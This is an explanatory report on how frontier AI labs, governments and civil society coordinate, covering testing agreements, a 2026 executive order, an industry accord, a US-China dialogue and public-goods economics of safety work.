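# How AI labs, governments and civil society coordinate on frontier AI

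## Who has to coordinate on frontier AI, and what does coordination mean here?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, usually called labs, develop them. Governments are responsible for public safety and have the legal powers to protect it. Civil society covers the organisations outside both, including research nonprofits, independent evaluators, incident databases and public-interest groups. These actors have to coordinate because one of them rarely has all the knowledge, powers and public trust needed to deal with a dangerous model.

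Suppose a lab finds in testing that its new model can break into a control system that many electricity companies use. The lab knows this before anyone else, and it can hold back the release. It cannot repair the control systems, and it probably does not know whether a foreign intelligence service already has a similar tool. A government may know that and may have the power to order repairs, but somebody has to tell it about the test before it can act. If the lab and the government then announce that the danger has passed, many people may not believe them, since both have reasons to play down the risk. An outside group that has examined the model may be the only party the public trusts.

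The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and the University of Cambridge, argues that no single country or actor can easily handle everything from spotting a risk to responding to it. Companies know most about how they build and release models, but outsiders cannot easily tell from corporate statements alone whether the promised safeguards are in place.

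Sources disagree about where the frontier lies. The World Internet Conference defines it by capability, sets no fixed threshold, and includes specialised models as well as systems built on top of models, such as robots. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines it by the computing power used in training, for which 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations had become a common threshold. Belfield uses computing power because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and a regulator who wants a say before then needs a quantity that can be measured in advance. The definition also affects who has to take part. Belfield's points to between five and ten very large companies, while a capability definition that includes specialised models could bring in a small firm with a powerful biology model.

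### What each actor knows and can compel

In the table, testing institutes are government bodies that examine AI models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US government has since renamed. Critical-infrastructure operators run services that society cannot go long without, such as power, water and hospitals.

| Actor | What it knows | What it can compel | To whom it answers |
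|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | How they trained a model, what their tests found, how customers use it, what has gone wrong internally | Their own staff; users, through terms of service | Boards, investors, customers, regulators, courts |
| Cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power and how heavily they use it, though often not for what | Customers, by refusing or ending service under contract | Investors, customers, governments where the data centres stand |
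| Regulators | What companies must file, plus complaints and the findings of investigations | Companies in their jurisdiction: records, corrections, fines, sometimes withdrawal of a product | Legislatures, ministers, courts |
| Testing institutes | How models from several labs perform on the institute's own tests | Usually nothing; labs grant access by agreement | The government department they belong to |
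| Security agencies | Who is trying to steal or misuse models, and how; much of this is secret | Suspects and holders of evidence, within the law | Heads of government, courts, legislative oversight committees |
| Critical-infrastructure operators | Which systems they run, how these fail, what an outage would do | Their own staff; suppliers, through contracts | Owners, customers, sector regulators |
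| Civil society | How AI affects users, what independent tests and incident records show | Nobody directly; it can publish, campaign and sometimes sue | Members, boards, funders |

The actors who learn about a model first have little power beyond their own company, while those with power over others mostly learn about it second-hand. The rows also overlap, since Google is both a lab and a cloud provider. A single government may contain a dozen bodies with an interest in the same case, and it has to coordinate them before it can coordinate with anyone else. The US Justice Department set up a task force in October 2026 partly to stop its own investigators and prosecutors from getting in one another's way on AI cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term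 for AI.)

### Coordination as the management of dependencies

Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, which is narrower than the word's everyday meaning. If nobody's results depend on what anybody else does, there is nothing to coordinate. The definition does not require goodwill or a common goal, so it suits AI labs, which are commercial rivals. Malone and Crowston expected interdependent actors to have conflicting interests, and they counted competition as one way of managing dependencies.

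Malone and Crowston's survey matches kinds of dependency with ways of managing them, and the control-system case contains several. The electricity companies cannot start repairs until the lab tells them what is wrong. This is a prerequisite dependency, managed by notification, sequencing and tracking. The companies' engineers must also be able to act on the lab's warning. Malone and Crowston call this usability, and their remedies include standardisation and asking the users what they need. Labs and governments may all want the same few specialists to examine the model in the same week, which calls for a priority order, a budget or some form of bidding. And if one lab holds back its model while a rival releases an equally dangerous one, the delay achieves little, so the two labs need to synchronise their releases.

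The list is useful mainly for diagnosing problems. If a government cannot use the reports it receives, demanding more notifications will produce more unusable reports.

Efforts to manage a dependency also vary widely in ambition. *The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters, 2018) distinguishes negative coordination, in which organisations avoid damaging one another's work, from positive coordination, in which they look for solutions that benefit all of them. The Justice Department's effort to keep its investigators from getting in one another's way is negative coordination. A lab, a security agency and the electricity companies working out a repair together would be positive coordination.

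### From notice to integration

Peters reproduces a nine-step scale that Les Metcalfe devised to study coordination within the European Union. At the lowest step, ministers decide independently. In the next steps they exchange information, consult, avoid divergence and seek agreement. The upper steps run from arbitration through central limits to a single government strategy. Peters thinks very few sets of organisations would reach the top. The upper steps are also hard to apply to frontier AI because they require a central authority that can settle disputes between ministers. Rival states have no such authority above them, and neither do labs in different countries, so a shorter scale of four steps fits better.

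**Mutual notice.** Each actor tells the others what it has found or is about to do, but still decides alone. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government task force, told AI labs to report incidents. For notice to be mutual, the government would also have to tell labs what it knows, for instance about attempts to steal their models. Even departments of the same government fail to notify each other. Peters recalls that after the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security made passports compulsory for Americans travelling to Canada and Mexico without informing the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them.

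**Joint procedures** are agreements to do certain things in the same way or by the same date, while each actor keeps its own decisions. On 3 December 2026, US officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments don't give anyone outside a company a vote on whether it trains or releases a model.

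In **joint decisions**, one actor cannot go ahead without another's consent. Belfield sketches a process in which a lab planning a very large training run would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, independent assessors would comment on it, and in time a regulator would have to approve it. A similar check could apply before release. Few governments seem ready for this. The World Internet Conference found that only five of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, a category that includes licensing and the power to suspend a system.

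**Integration** means that the actors come under one authority, one plan or one organisation. On the scale that Mashek (2015) made for colleges in *Capacities and Institutional Supported Needed along the Collaboration Continuum*, it is the point at which an observer can no longer distinguish the constituent parts. The frontier AI example is again a proposal. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the labs that would begin with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

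Each higher step requires more negotiation and gives up more freedom, so a merger is wasteful when notice is enough to manage a dependency. But even the lower steps are far from complete. More than half of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation methods, while fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and running joint exercises. Governments appear to join forums more readily than they set up routine warnings, although these scores rest on public information and would miss any secret channels between security agencies.

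### Polycentric governance and orchestration

Every step short of integration leaves several bodies making decisions. Political scientists call this polycentric governance, in which many formally independent bodies take one another into account through competition, contracts, cooperation or an agreed way of settling disputes. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where reformers considered the many local governments chaotic. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the reformers' case by studying policing, and found no instance in which a large centralised police department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Efficiency was also higher where a few bodies supplied radio communication and crime-laboratory work to the whole area.

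Police departments are a loose analogy for labs. They do not compete to release products first, and a failure in one suburb mostly stays there, whereas a stolen model can be copied anywhere within hours. The combination of many separate operators with a few shared technical services may still carry over to AI, where those services could include common test methods or a common incident record. It is also an open question in each case whether formally independent bodies behave like a system or simply ignore one another.

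Orchestration is one way to steer a system that has no commander. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, define it as enlisting an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, in pursuit of a joint governance goal. They contrast it with delegation, in which a principal grants authority to an agent and can take it back. An orchestrator looks for an intermediary that already shares its aims, then offers money, guidance or public endorsement. It gains some influence by attaching conditions to that support, but it cannot force an intermediary that loses interest to continue.

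US policy in late 2026 looked much like orchestration. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The fit is imperfect because the US government could command the labs if Congress passed a law, so it is orchestrating partly by choice. Abbott and colleagues expect governments to choose orchestration when they have little capacity of their own or when many actors could block a formal grant of power.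 They add that orchestration makes it easier to avoid blame.

The two methods also tend to fail differently. A delegate is typically able to do the job but unwilling. An orchestrator picks partners for their goals, so it often ends up with ones that lack the necessary abilities. Support can also backfire. In the 1990s, European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. As the banks succeeded, they came to depend less on their home markets, and during the debates on a European banking union many of them broke with their governments and lobbied for European oversight. A government that promotes its own labs as national champions runs a comparable risk.

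### Why the actors stay separate, and the case for joining them

Labs compete for customers, staff and investment, and a detailed warning about a dangerous capability also reveals to rivals what the lab has built. Security agencies guard their sources. Peters observes that public organisations hoard information even when sharing it would advance their own goals, because information gives them power. Sovereignty is the obstacle to coordination between states. The World Internet Conference suggests making existing rules, test results and emergency procedures work together, rather than adopting a single system, while different systems of government coexist.

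Independence is a different sort of reason, because here separation is valuable for its own sake. Criticism loses most of its value when the critic joins the organisation being criticised, and the problem starts well before full integration. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials who said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money, and both sides may well be right. The centre is short of money, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

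Mergers can also fail to solve a coordination problem and instead move it inside one organization. Peters points to the US Department of Defense, whose four services have kept separate cultures since 1947 and still do not always work well together.

There is still a serious case for integration. Malone and Crowston, summarising work in economics, note that a single hierarchy may be cheaper when every exchange between separate organisations needs lawyers, auditors and negotiation. Arrangements between labs and governments clearly carry such costs. A joint project would also remove, at least among its members, the fear that a rival will release first, which is the dependency that notice and procedures handle worst. Belfield argues that an allied project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or by single states. He thinks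 it is feasible because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. Governments could offer access to those chips as the reward for joining.

Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving progress, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. His plan also leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, so for years it would integrate only one bloc and leave the dependency between blocs, arguably the most dangerous one, to weaker methods. He also proposes an international agency, separate from the joint project and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor how states regulate frontier AI.

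## Which agreements and bodies connect labs, governments and civil society?

As of December 2026, labs, governments and civil society rely on a handful of agreements and bodies, most of them less than a year old. The agreements are voluntary, and none appears to carry a legal penalty for withdrawing. Neither the joint project nor the international agency that Belfield proposed exists.

### Testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

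The oldest American links are testing agreements between individual companies and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under the May agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A released model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, for example, and an evaluator who sees only the refusal learns little about what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards. The version without safeguards is therefore probably the most useful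 thing a lab can provide.

Labs choose whether to hand over their models, and CAISI cannot block a release over bad test results. A lab that withdrew would not face a fine, but it would lose the chance to hear about problems its staff had missed, and it would annoy a government that is also a potential customer.

The terms can also change with the government. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces the official announcement, which links the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. A later administration could presumably ask for new terms too.

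Testing by UK AISI is similarly voluntary, so a lab that refused it could still release its model. The British institute's larger budget should allow more thorough tests. Government institutes sometimes run joint tests.

Each of these arrangements is between a lab and a government body, and civil society groups are not party to them. Outside researchers learn what the testers found only if the lab or the institute publishes it.

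### Pre-release scrutiny under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that opened a second route for government scrutiny. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their advanced cyber capabilities. Officials had 60 days to develop those tests and design a voluntary framework for labs. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the framework's deadline as 1 August.

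Under the framework, the lab whose new model can break into the control systems of electricity companies could first ask the government whether the model was covered. If the NSA's director decided that it was, the lab could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received the model. The lab and the government would choose those partners together. They might pick a few utilities, which could then find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals had the same tool.

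The 30 days are a maximum, so a lab could offer a week and still comply with the framework. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release.

The scheme's threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI might still examine that model if its developer had signed a testing agreement. The order does not mention CAISI by name or make clear how the two routes fit together. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the scheme, and they need only consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Two parts of the government could each run their own tests on the same model, and the lab might not learn much about the classified ones, since officials share those assessments "as appropriate".

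Labs can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and one clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. For labs that do take part, the order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property safeguards, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company worried about leaks would need another legal basis, such as a contract. The order mentions criminal penalties only in a separate section, which tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

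Under the order, officials should help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Operators can also join a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The order gives civil society no comparable role. A nonprofit evaluator could conceivably become a trusted partner, but only if both the developer and the government wanted it to.

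### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 covers what companies do internally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is one page long, followed by a page of signatures.

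The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from breaking into technical systems.
- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes the faults they find.
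- **An independent external auditor or evaluator**, who assesses the same controls from outside.
- **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with the problems.

Large companies already check their accounts in roughly this way, but a financial auditor applies rules that somebody else has written. The accord has no such rules yet, because the signatories promised only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Since the companies have only until the end of the year to hire their auditors, some auditors may well start work before anyone has decided what counts as a pass.

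The audit results also stay largely inside the company. The auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to send their findings to the government, the other signatories or the public. An audit could find a serious weakness in one lab's controls, and other labs with the same weakness might not hear of it.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord describes turning its steps into law only as something that may make sense "over time". Other laws may still apply. Several states have passed laws on transparency plans and the reporting of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, so a signatory that dropped its audits might be breaking the law there.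 A company that breaks a public promise can also face a deception claim under US consumer law. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover much of what the accord covers.

Keeping the promise to meet regularly on standards may be legally riskier than breaking it. Competitors who agree on how they will all behave can violate antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the standards meetings may raise antitrust concerns too. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise saying as little as possible at these meetings, even though they are supposed to produce the common standards.

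Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have CAISI agreements and also signed the accord. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but had no CAISI agreements as of May. Huang has since resigned from Nvidia, and his successor will have to decide how seriously to take the accord, which is not legally binding.

No civil society organisation signed. A nonprofit could take part indirectly if a company hired it as the external evaluator, but the company would then be choosing and paying the organisation that assesses it.

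### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI so that the United States stays in the lead. The four officials who run it are Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, chief technology officer at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office.

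The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count starts at the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027. The accord's signatories aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If both dates hold, the force will have almost no time to use those reviews.

The force's influence over companies seems to come mainly from the posts its leaders already hold. The FTC can investigate companies and take them to court, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. A lab that ignored the force's instruction to report incidents might not be breaking any law, but it would be refusing officials who have other ways to put pressure on it. In practice, only the president can hold the force to its deadline.

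This is the American body in which civil society comes closest to an official role. Trump listed consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations among those the force should coordinate with, alongside infrastructure providers and AI companies. All have the same formal standing, but the companies' leaders signed an accord with the president at the White House and the companies met officials again in December, while the other groups have been invited to give their views. None of the force's four leaders comes from civil society, and being consulted does not entitle a group to see test results or have its objections included in the report.

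### The leaders' statement and the October meeting

The broadest link outside the United States is a joint statement of 21 September, initiated by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, the original signatories included representatives of 21 countries. Among these countries were Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed, and nine more countries joined soon afterwards.

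The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which matters to governments that will use frontier models but have no testing institute of their own.

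None of this is binding. The "mandatory" testing becomes mandatory only when a government passes a law requiring it, and a signatory that never does so faces embarrassment at most. The United States and China, where most of the leading labs are based, did not sign. The signatories can still regulate what companies sell in their own countries, and several of them are large markets. But a rule about sales would not cover a model that a lab was still training or using internally.

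Støre and Stubb hosted a follow-up meeting online on 28 October with 22 countries and the European Commission. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, advised against building an "elaborate new international architecture" at the outset, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. He proposed that small groups of interested countries from different regions each take on one practical task, such as an incident reporting pilot, with voluntary participation and adoption. Such work can begin without a treaty, but if a group loses interest, nobody is responsible for finishing it.

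The statement calls for independent evaluators, but its signatories are political leaders. Civil society may have a larger role in another forum Wong mentioned, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore convenes. It brings together researchers, developers and governments, and has produced an agreed list of research priorities. Outside experts take part directly, but the exchange has no authority over labs.

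### The US-China AI dialogue

China and the United States, the two countries missing from the leaders' statement, have their own channel, run by economic officials. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Their teams held a first exchange in September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange in the usual diplomatic language as candid, in-depth and constructive.

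A few days later Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. He and Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American version differed mainly in the name, with the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

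It is less clear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. UDN reported that the separate session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unconfirmed whether that session went ahead. An earlier report on Bessent's plans, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), had placed the dialogue in Shenzhen, so the two governments may regard the summit as the promised exchange or as preparation for it.

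Two announcements followed the summit. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, a notable change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent was more specific, describing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* an understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This political commitment would be very hard to verify, because a person who approves whatever the software recommends would also count as involved.

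The incident channel would be more useful day to day, but its details are still unsettled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu, interviewed by AFP, asked whether the text defines an incident and who the contacts are on each side. Researcher Christopher LaRoche explains in the same article why the channel matters. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government would convince the second that it had not ordered an attack.

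To answer such a call, the US government would first have to know what had happened. If the agents belonged to an American lab, the government would depend on the lab to share the facts from its records quickly. The usefulness of the channel to Beijing is therefore limited by the government's arrangements with American labs, most of which are voluntary. China would need the same kind of information from its own labs.

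Because the dialogue runs through the trade negotiations, a trade dispute could also interrupt it. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce faces a deadline in January. The summit still went ahead, and Bessent insists that the military understanding has nothing to do with competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve such talks, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

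If either government stopped attending, the other could complain but not enforce anything. The named participants are all officials, and labs and civil society have no reported role.

### Links that exist and links that are missing

In the table's last column, "seat" means that civil society organisations take part in the work itself, and "consultation" means that officials hear their views but need not act on them.

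| Between whom | What exists | What is missing | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs and the US government | CAISI's testing agreements; voluntary access under the June order; the Super Intelligence Force's instruction to report incidents | A federal duty to submit a model before release; a clear division of work between CAISI and the NSA | Absent |
| Labs and the UK government | Testing by UK AISI, by agreement | A power to demand access | Absent |
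| US labs with one another | The accord's regular meetings; the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | Agreed standards, though a Standards Authority for Frontier AI is planned; a duty to share audit findings | Absent, unless a company hires a nonprofit as its evaluator |
| US government and civil society | The Super Intelligence Force's consultations | Access to test results; a say in the final report | Consulted |
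| Governments behind the leaders' statement | The statement; the October meeting | Binding commitments; agreed categories of incident | Absent from the list of signatories |
| Those governments and the US or China | Nothing through the statement | A signature from either country | Absent |
| The US and China | The AI dialogue; an agreement to set up an incident channel | A public definition of an incident; named contacts; confirmation of the 27 November session | Absent |
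| US labs and Chinese labs | Nothing under these agreements | A direct way to warn one another | Absent |
| Researchers, developers and governments across borders | Singapore's International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Authority over labs | Seat |

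## Who pays for safety work that benefits everyone?

Almost every agreement between labs and governments is voluntary, so each actor decides for itself how much money, staff time and delay to put into safety. Much of this safety work is a public good, meaning it benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. A better test for dangerous biological knowledge helps every lab that reads about it, and a lab that secures its model against theft also protects people with no connection to the lab. Economists have long studied what happens to such goods when nobody can force the beneficiaries to pay.

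### A testing facility that nobody builds

Suppose a government, a large lab and a small lab could share a facility for testing models. It costs 10 units to build and is worth 6 to the government, 4 to the large lab and 3 to the small one. The total value is 13, so building it would leave the three better off by 3 overall. But the government would lose 4 by building it alone, and either lab would lose more. Even the government and the large lab together would only break even, so each of them waits and nobody builds it.

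A deal among all three could work if they divided the cost suitably. An equal split would cost each of them 3.33, more than the facility is worth to the small lab. Each actor also has a reason to understate how much it values the facility. If the small lab claims a value of only 1, the declared total is 11, and the others may agree to pay nearly everything. If all three understate their values, the facility will look like a bad investment.

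Now suppose the facility is worth 12 to the government. The government builds it for a net gain of 2, while the labs receive benefits worth 7 and pay nothing. The labs are free-riding, but the facility still gets built. However, the government will design it for its own needs. It would not build an extension that cost 3 and was worth 2 to the government and 2 to the labs, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

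### The largest member of an alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) studied the same problem among military allies in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. Each country buys defence until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to that country. The alliance would do best to keep buying until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to all the members combined. Because the members decide separately, the alliance ends up with too little defence by its own members' standards.

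Large members also bear a larger share of the costs than they receive of the benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two countries with the same tastes and income per head, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, where Big Atlantis has twice the population. Suppose Big Atlantis starts by paying twice as much. An extra unit of defence costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, so either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back. In the simplest version of the model, Little Atlantis ends up paying nothing.

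The evidence came mainly from NATO. Among 14 members in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their output on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.490, where 1 would be a perfect match. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. Its troops were fighting an independence movement in Angola, and such spending has a private benefit, which a country gets for itself whatever its allies do.

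NATO funded its common pipelines and supply depots differently. Each member paid a negotiated, fixed percentage of whatever the alliance built. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent on this infrastructure was −0.538, so smaller countries tended to pay relatively more. This fits the theory, because a member that pays a fixed percentage of each addition no longer bears the full cost of that addition. But the test isn't clean, because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, most of which were small. The sample was also small, at fourteen countries.

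The theory suggests that labs will do plenty of safety work that also benefits them. A lab that secures its servers protects both the public and its own trade secrets. Publishing a good test method mostly helps rivals, so labs will probably do too little of it. Olson and Zeckhauser considered appeals to conscience useless in such cases and recommended changing the incentives. If a lab had a fixed 10% share in a joint testing fund, every dollar it agreed to add would bring nine from the other members.

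They also thought that the large member is usually in a weaker bargaining position, since it loses most if it carries out a threat to stop paying. A government that depends on its testing institute to warn it of dangerous models can hardly pressure the labs to contribute by threatening to close the institute.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Different countries' defence spending more or less adds up. With other public goods, the amount available to everyone can be the smallest individual contribution or the largest, as Hirshleifer (1983) described in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. In the table, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the efforts of three actors, and X is the protection they all receive. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training,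 and anyone who has them can run a copy.

| Case | Formula | Frontier AI tasks | Who should bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Recording incidents; repairing software flaws that models could exploit | All who benefit, in fixed shares, with the work going to whoever does it most cheaply |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | Keeping weights from thieves; holding back a dangerous model when rivals could release an equivalent | Every lab, up to a common minimum, with help for those that cannot afford it |
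| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | Inventing a test for hidden capabilities; developing a safety technique that others can copy | The best-placed team does the work and the others share the cost |

Some tasks fall in between. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction, gives a formula for them, X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with the contributions x ranked from smallest to largest. If all the weights w are 1, this is total effort. If w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, it is weakest link. Safeguards against misuse probably fall between these two cases. A criminal whom one lab refuses can try another, so the laxest lab matters most, but the strict labs still stop people who give up after one refusal.

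Containment shows why the distinction matters for spending. In a hypothetical case, three labs hold equally dangerous models. Over a year of attempted thefts, one lab has a 0.99 chance of keeping its weights safe, another has 0.95 and the third has 0.80. A thief who knows this will target the third lab, so everyone's protection is the lowest of the three, 0.80. It stays at 0.80 even if the safest lab spends a fortune to reach 0.999, but if the least secure lab reaches 0.95, the chance of a theft falls from one in five to one in twenty. The safest lab might therefore do more for the public by paying for its rival's security than by improving its own, though its shareholders would probably object.

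The calculation assumes a single attacker who can tell which lab is weakest. If each lab faced a separate attack and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all three held would be 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.75. An improvement at any lab would then raise that chance. But bringing the least secure lab up to 0.95 would raise it to about 0.89, while bringing the most secure lab up to 0.999 would add less than one percentage point.

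In Varian's model, actors working independently each compare their own benefit from a working system with the cost of their effort. Under total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even though another actor that cares less about the result might be able to do it more cheaply. Under best shot, a single actor also does everything. Under weakest link, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the actor with the lowest ratio sets the level for all. A lab with poor security and little reputation to lose could therefore set the level for the entire industry. Adding more labs makes this problem worse because any newcomer may be the new weakest link, whereas under total effort a newcomer may be the cheapest contributor.

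Theory nevertheless predicts the most free-riding under best shot and the least under weakest link, where an actor that cuts its own effort also cuts its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in experiments where players moved one after another (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*).

Under weakest link, everyone may settle at a low level of effort because they expect the others to. Varian shows that if the actors move in turn, they reach the highest level that the least motivated one will accept, so a lab can help by visibly committing first. The law can help too. Under total effort, a court can make the actor that could have prevented the failure most cheaply pay for the harm to others. Under weakest link this is generally inadequate, and Varian recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below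 it. With such a standard, everyone also knows what level of effort to expect from the others.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the testing-facility example, everybody knew what the facility cost and what it was worth. But labs and governments do not know how much safety work is enough to avoid a catastrophe, and experiments suggest that not knowing this kind of threshold can destroy cooperation.

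In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15 from a separate fund that they could not spend on chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. The researchers did not mention climate change to the students, so the results may apply to other dangers.

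Half of the groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per member. For the rest, a computerised spinning wheel would afterwards choose a threshold between 100 and 200. In each half, some groups were unsure how much they would lose, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

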